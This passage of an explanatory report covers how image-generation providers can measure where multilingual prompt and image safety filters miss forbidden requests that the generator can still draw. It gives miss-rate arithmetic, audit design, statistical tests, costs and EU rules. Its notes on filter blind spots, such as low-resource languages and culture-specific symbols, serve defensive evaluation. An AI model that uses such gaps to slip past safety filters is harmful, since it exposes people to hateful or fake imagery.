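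The subset is also small. The percentages are consistent with about 180 culture-specific prompts and 140 controls, so the 0.7-point difference at SDXL's image filter amounts to one control prompt. A prompt counted as passed even if the generator failed to draw the harmful detail, so the pass rates don't measure gaps in filter coverage.

Prompts that depend on local knowledge are not always harder to catch. Llama Guard 4, a newer text filter from Meta, blocked more of the culture-specific prompts (54.4%) than the controls (50.5%). Among hate prompts, the gap was 16.5 percentage points. The filter was weakest on culture-specific religious prompts, blocking 37.1%. Jang and colleagues suggest that many culture-specific prompts still contain a recognisable cue, while religious harm often depends entirely on a symbol.

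In another of their experiments, a language model rated how harmful each prompt was on a scale from 0 to 10, and supplying the missing knowledge helped. On culture-specific prompts, its average rating rose from 6.92 to 7.74 when it received background on the right region, while on the controls it hardly changed. Background on the wrong region lowered the ratings. On the East Asian prompts, the model averaged 7.67 with East Asian background, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European background. A service would therefore need to know where a picture will be used, and the prompt's language is a poor guide to that, since someone who writes in Spanish may be in Mexico, Spain or the United States.

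### Wasted pictures and false blocks

A prompt filter can refuse a request before the generator starts. With an image filter, the provider has already paid to generate every picture it blocks, and the user has waited without getting one. The check itself adds little to that wait. In tests by Singh and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron filter took 76 milliseconds to check a picture with text, far less time than a generator needs to make a picture. ShieldGemma 2 needs a separate check for each rule, although a provider can reuse much of the computation.

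False blocks are probably the larger problem. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures are forbidden, and a filter misses 10% of those and wrongly blocks 8% of the rest, rates close to ShieldGemma 2's results for sexual content. It would block 900 forbidden pictures and 7,920 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocked pictures would be harmless. The real proportion should be lower if ordinary pictures are easier to judge than the test pictures.

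Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but lets more forbidden pictures through. If the score *s* really is the probability of a violation, a provider should block a picture when

*s* > *C*(false block) / (*C*(false block) + *C*(miss))

where *C* is the cost of each mistake. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false block, the threshold is 0.1. The costs differ between kinds of harm, so one threshold for everything is unlikely to be right.

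Some filters are far too strict by default. In the ShieldGemma Team's test, GPT-4o mini caught every violent picture but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 70% of the harmless ones. Pictures containing text can also cause false blocks. Singh and colleagues found that Nemotron wrongly flagged 3% of harmless documents, charts and diagrams on average. Most of the errors were on scanned documents, which can resemble private records.

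### What an image filter adds to an uneven prompt filter

When a system filters both prompts and images, the share of forbidden requests that produce a forbidden picture is the share that the prompt filter misses and the generator can draw, multiplied by the image filter's miss rate on those pictures. Suppose the generator can draw every request, and the prompt filter misses 5% of forbidden requests in English and 50% in another language. If the image filter misses 10% of the resulting pictures in both cases, 0.5% of forbidden requests succeed in English and 5% in the other language. The image filter reduces the difference from 45 percentage points to 4.5, but forbidden requests in the second language are still ten times as likely to succeed.

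Even a weak image filter can be worth adding, because it may catch requests that the prompt filter misses. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the prompt filter alone stopped 7.9% of the CuRSE-Bench controls, and the image filter alone stopped 8.6%. Together they stopped 16.4%, almost the sum of the two.

Checking the image barely helps with harm that the image filter rarely recognises. If the filter misses 97% of the pictures, about the average for the culture-specific prompts, the failure rate in the second language falls only from 50% to 48.5%. A better prompt filter may help more with offensive text, because the words are usually typed in the prompt, where a filter that covers their language can check them directly.

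## How can a provider find out where its filter falls behind its generator?

Lists of supported languages rarely include error rates, so a provider has to measure the coverage gap itself by testing its generator and its filters on the same requests, one language at a time.

### Choosing the languages

A provider can begin with a quick test of which languages the generator understands. This is better than starting from the filter's list of languages, because the gap is likely to be widest in languages that the generator understands but the list omits. The provider gives the generator a few hundred harmless prompts in every language the text encoder might handle, then scores the images with Saxon and Wang's cross-consistency score or has a vision model check each one against the English version of its prompt. The audit should include any language in which the generator gets a meaningful share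 of the prompts right, whether or not the service advertises it.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing about 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six levels of available training text. This selection suits research on how safety varies with the amount of training text, but a provider that followed it could leave out a language its generator handles well.

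A provider doesn't need to test every language in the same depth. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests full tests for a priority group of languages, basic tests for more languages and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. The guide concerns weapons and hacking, but the same tiers would work for images. It also recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate evasion, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

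### Writing matched requests

For each language, the audit needs forbidden requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Otherwise the test may be too easy, as SEALGuard's probably was. Each request also needs an English version, so that the provider can compare results in the two languages item by item.

Even a perfectly translated prompt may not be an equivalent test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two language models by government institutes from eight countries and the European Union. One prompt, meant to test for copyright violations, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so the request was no longer forbidden. An image provider could have the same problem with a cartoon character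 that is under copyright in some countries but not in others.

Translated requests also leave out local slang and local harms, so the provider needs a second set that native speakers write from scratch, including code-mixed and regional versions. The provider can't compare these requests with English ones item by item, but they can reveal failures that the translated set would miss.

### Recording what each layer does

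The provider runs each request through the generator in a closed test environment with the filters off, and also runs it through each filter separately. People then label each picture as forbidden, harmless or unusable. The "unusable" label keeps damaged pictures from being counted as safe behaviour, which happened with the diffusion models that could not follow Chinese.

This table shows invented results for 200 forbidden requests in one language:

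| | Prompt filter passed it | Prompt filter blocked it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator drew it | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Generator did not draw it | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Here *c* is 60% and *m* is 50%. From those two figures, the gap could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Because the provider tested both parts on the same requests, it can count the gap directly, and finds 50 of 200, or 25%. The other 50 requests that the filter passed do no harm yet, but they could if a new generator can draw them.

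A generator makes a different picture each time, so testing each request once is not enough. If it draws a request correctly in 30% of independent attempts, someone who tries four times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

The provider also needs to test the system with every component switched on, because a rewriting model may change the text before the generator receives it. For each request, the log should record whether the prompt filter, the model's own refusal, the image filter or a technical fault stopped it. A provider has the internal records to separate these causes, which Chu and colleagues could not do from outside when GPT Image 2 returned fewer pictures in English than in Chinese.

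Some forbidden pictures are illegal to make, even in a test. For those categories, the provider has to use harmless prompts to estimate how well the generator understands each language, and test the prompt filter on text alone.

The provider should repeat the audit whenever it changes the text encoder, rewriting model, translator or filter, because each change can alter the results in any language. It should also withhold part of the test set from the developers who fix the filter, since they might otherwise fix only the failures they are shown. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing the prompts.

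### How many requests are enough?

If a filter misses 20 of 200 forbidden requests, its measured miss rate is 10%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 6.6% to 14.9%.

A filter that catches all 200 independent forbidden requests in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1.5%. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no misses in 200 requests is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.5%. If the 200 requests cover five kinds of harm equally, there are only 40 of each, and no misses in 40 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 7% for that kind.

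These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but a filter that misses one wording of an idea will probably miss others. If a test has *n* requests in groups of *k*, and *ρ* is the correlation within a group, the test is worth about *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent requests. With 40 ideas in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests are worth about 67, and the range around a 10% miss rate widens to between 4.8% and 19.5%. A provider should therefore add new ideas to the test rather than reword old ones.

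### Averages and flips

Suppose a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests in 19 languages and 60% in one other. The average miss rate is 7.75%, which looks tolerable. If the provider weights the average by traffic and the weak language accounts for 1% of it, the figure drops to about 5.6%.

Real filters can vary even more between languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites a test in which the open filter WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.9 on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3 on another language used there. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails dropped from 66.5 to 0.06, but if the researchers used its Classic tier, it did not support the weaker language.

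Lucas and colleagues recommend publishing the gap between English and each other language, and the worst gap. But the worst result is usually partly due to chance. If 20 languages all had a true miss rate of 10%, and each was tested with 200 requests, the highest measured rate would typically be about 14%. A provider should therefore retest its worst languages with new requests before ranking them.

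Matched requests also allow the provider to count flips, which are requests that the filter misses in one language but catches in the other. Let *a* be the number it misses only in the other language and *b* the number it misses only in English. McNemar's test then gives *z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*). Suppose the filter misses 20 of 200 requests in English and 30 in the other language:

- If it misses 12 requests only in the other language and 2 only in English, *z* is 2.7, which is good evidence that the filter is weaker in the other language.
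- If it misses 30 only in the other language and 20 only in English, *z* is only 1.4, although the two miss rates are the same as before.

If a provider counted only the requests that fail outside English, almost any filter would look biased. In the institutes' joint test, answers that were acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as common as the reverse, and the models' privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages. A rewording control, which the PLACES study lacked, would show how many of the changes in results between languages are noise.

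### How test sets mislead

A bad translation can make a generator look less capable than it is. Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation?*, had proficient speakers check three of the word lists in CoCo-CroLa, the benchmark that uses the cross-consistency score. The speakers questioned 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. Some objections were only about formality, but others were about serious errors, such as the Japanese list using the word for rock music instead of the word for a stone. AltDiffusion seemed unable to generate a suit from the Chinese prompt until the researchers corrected the translation.

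A translation error that makes a forbidden request harmless distorts two figures in an audit. The filter rightly passes the request, but the provider counts a miss. The generator then draws something harmless, and the provider concludes that the generator did not understand the request.

Saxon and colleagues also used a model that compares text across languages to measure how much closer each correction brought the word to its English meaning. Larger improvements in meaning generally led to better pictures in languages the generator handled well, but corrections made no clear difference in languages it handled very poorly, so translation errors do the most damage in the languages where an audit matters most. The text comparison takes little compute, so a provider can use it to decide which translations a person should check, provided the comparison model works well in that language. Comparing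 pictures is not a reliable substitute, since a Japanese word that produced motorcycles instead of bicycles hardly changed the cross-consistency score.

Ready-made safety tests have other weaknesses. Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of their design. Their scores for the safety benchmarks give these counts:

| Weakness | Number of the 27 safety benchmarks |
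|---|---|
| Not mainly of native origin | 20 |
| Western categories of harm, with no local changes | 12 |
| No provision for dialect or code-mixing | 18 |
| No systematic measure of false blocks | 22 |

These counts are approximate. One author did the original scoring, and when the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, their scores matched exactly only 51% of the time. Agreement was particularly low on native origin and dialect.

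The examples in the review are more persuasive than the scores. *IndoSafety*, an Indonesian benchmark, includes seven local categories of harm, such as regional separatism, that two widely used Western lists lack. In its tests, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in *FLAMES*, a test set that draws on Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese test sets. The *FLAMES* prompts were also more adversarial, so culture may explain only part of the difference.

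An automatic judge adds its own errors. Vij and colleagues found that a language model's verdicts differed from those of human evaluators on more than 5% of answers in six of ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The model often accepted answers that gave harmful information after an opening warning. Even modest errors can greatly inflate the measured miss rate when the true rate is low. If the true rate is 10% and a judge gets 10% of both harmful and harmless cases wrong, the measured rate is 18%. A provider should have native speakers check a sample of the judge's verdicts in every language, especially for pictures containing writing or local symbols.

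### What native speakers cost

Native speakers can write requests the way people really do, catch mistranslations and recognise local insults. For *RTP-LX*, a toxicity test set in 28 languages, the developers paid professional translators $19 to $54 an hour to adapt the text, according to Mustafa and Wu.

Suppose an audit needs 200 forbidden and 200 harmless requests per language. If one person takes five minutes to write each request and two others take two minutes each to check it, the work takes 60 hours and, at those rates, costs roughly $1,100 to $3,200. For 30 languages, that is about $34,000 to $97,000. Recruiting, grading the pictures and supporting people who have to look at disturbing ones would add to this.

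For a large provider, finding the right people may be harder than paying them. *AfriHate*, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Using native writers also doesn't guarantee a balanced test. About two-thirds of the contributors to *AraSafe*, an Arabic benchmark with writers from eight countries, came from Egypt. Careful translation can reduce the amount of native writing a provider needs. *LinguaSafe*, another benchmark, combined machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human correction, and cut the error rate in Bengali from 71% to 12%.

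### When the audit finds a gap

The provider can improve the filter, translate the prompts, restrict use of the language or accept the risk. Improving the filter is the best lasting solution because it keeps the service open and the user's words intact, but it takes time and labelled examples. Translation is faster and works well when it usually preserves the forbidden element. Accepting the risk is reasonable when the gap is small and the harm is mild, or when the image filter catches most of the forbidden pictures. While working on a better prompt filter, the provider can also make the image filter stricter for that language, though this will wrongly block more pictures.

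Restricting a language works immediately, but it affects many more people than the gap does. Suppose users send 10,000 prompts a day in a language, 1% of them are forbidden, and the gap is 25%. Refusing the whole language prevents 25 forbidden pictures and turns away 9,900 harmless requests, or 396 for each picture prevented. That may be justified if the pictures are fake nudes of real people, but not if they are merely vulgar.

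Lucas and colleagues argue that false refusals are unfair as well as inconvenient, and that a high rate of them allows "soft" censorship. Restricting a language takes the service away from people who did nothing wrong, while English speakers keep it even though the English filter also misses some requests.

Doing nothing is also unfair to speakers of the language. A hateful picture with a caption in their language will probably circulate mostly among them, and they can't know that the filter protects them less well. But anyone can be the subject of a fake picture, whatever language the prompt was in, so restriction protects people in general even though it burdens the speakers of one language.

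A temporary restriction is easier to defend if the provider announces it and limits it to the kinds of picture for which the audit found a serious gap. The provider should also hold English to the same standard. If it accepts a 5% miss rate in English, it has no good reason to block another language for a 6% miss rate. Lucas and colleagues want a system's documentation to state clearly which languages it falls short in.

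### What governments require and test

The European Union comes closest to requiring results by language. Article 42 of its Digital Services Act requires companies to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by each official language of the member states, according to the text the compliance company Prighter reproduces in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This would not cover Arabic, for example, no matter how many people in Europe use it. In the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the paragraph applies to very large online platforms and does not mention search engines.

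In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The Commission classed it as a very large search engine, so the duty to report accuracy by language does not appear to apply. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the rules that do apply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

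Those rules include Article 34, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services. The assessment must consider regional and linguistic aspects, according to the text on Prighter's page. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022) requires companies to repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical effect on the risks. If ChatGPT's image generator counts as part of the service, a major new version might require another assessment. The article does not require a miss rate for each language.

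A provider may learn little about misses even from published accuracy figures. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* criticises platforms' reports for having long omitted precision and recall. Figures based on successful appeals are a poor substitute, because users appeal when a filter blocks harmless content, not when it lets forbidden content through.

Outside the European Union, the main international promise is voluntary. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies promised, among other things, to develop test data and expertise for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitments an essential first step but also want independent testing and regular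 publication of the results.

In a joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, government institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models. People judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. The institutes ran the test only once per language, and most languages had few evaluators.

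In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this exercise and two others by the same network of institutes. They found no published joint test after July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute labelled answers in Kiswahili and later wrote new tasks on fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. In the July 2025 exercise, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. The exercises tested language models and agents, and no government institute appears to have published a comparable test of image generators.
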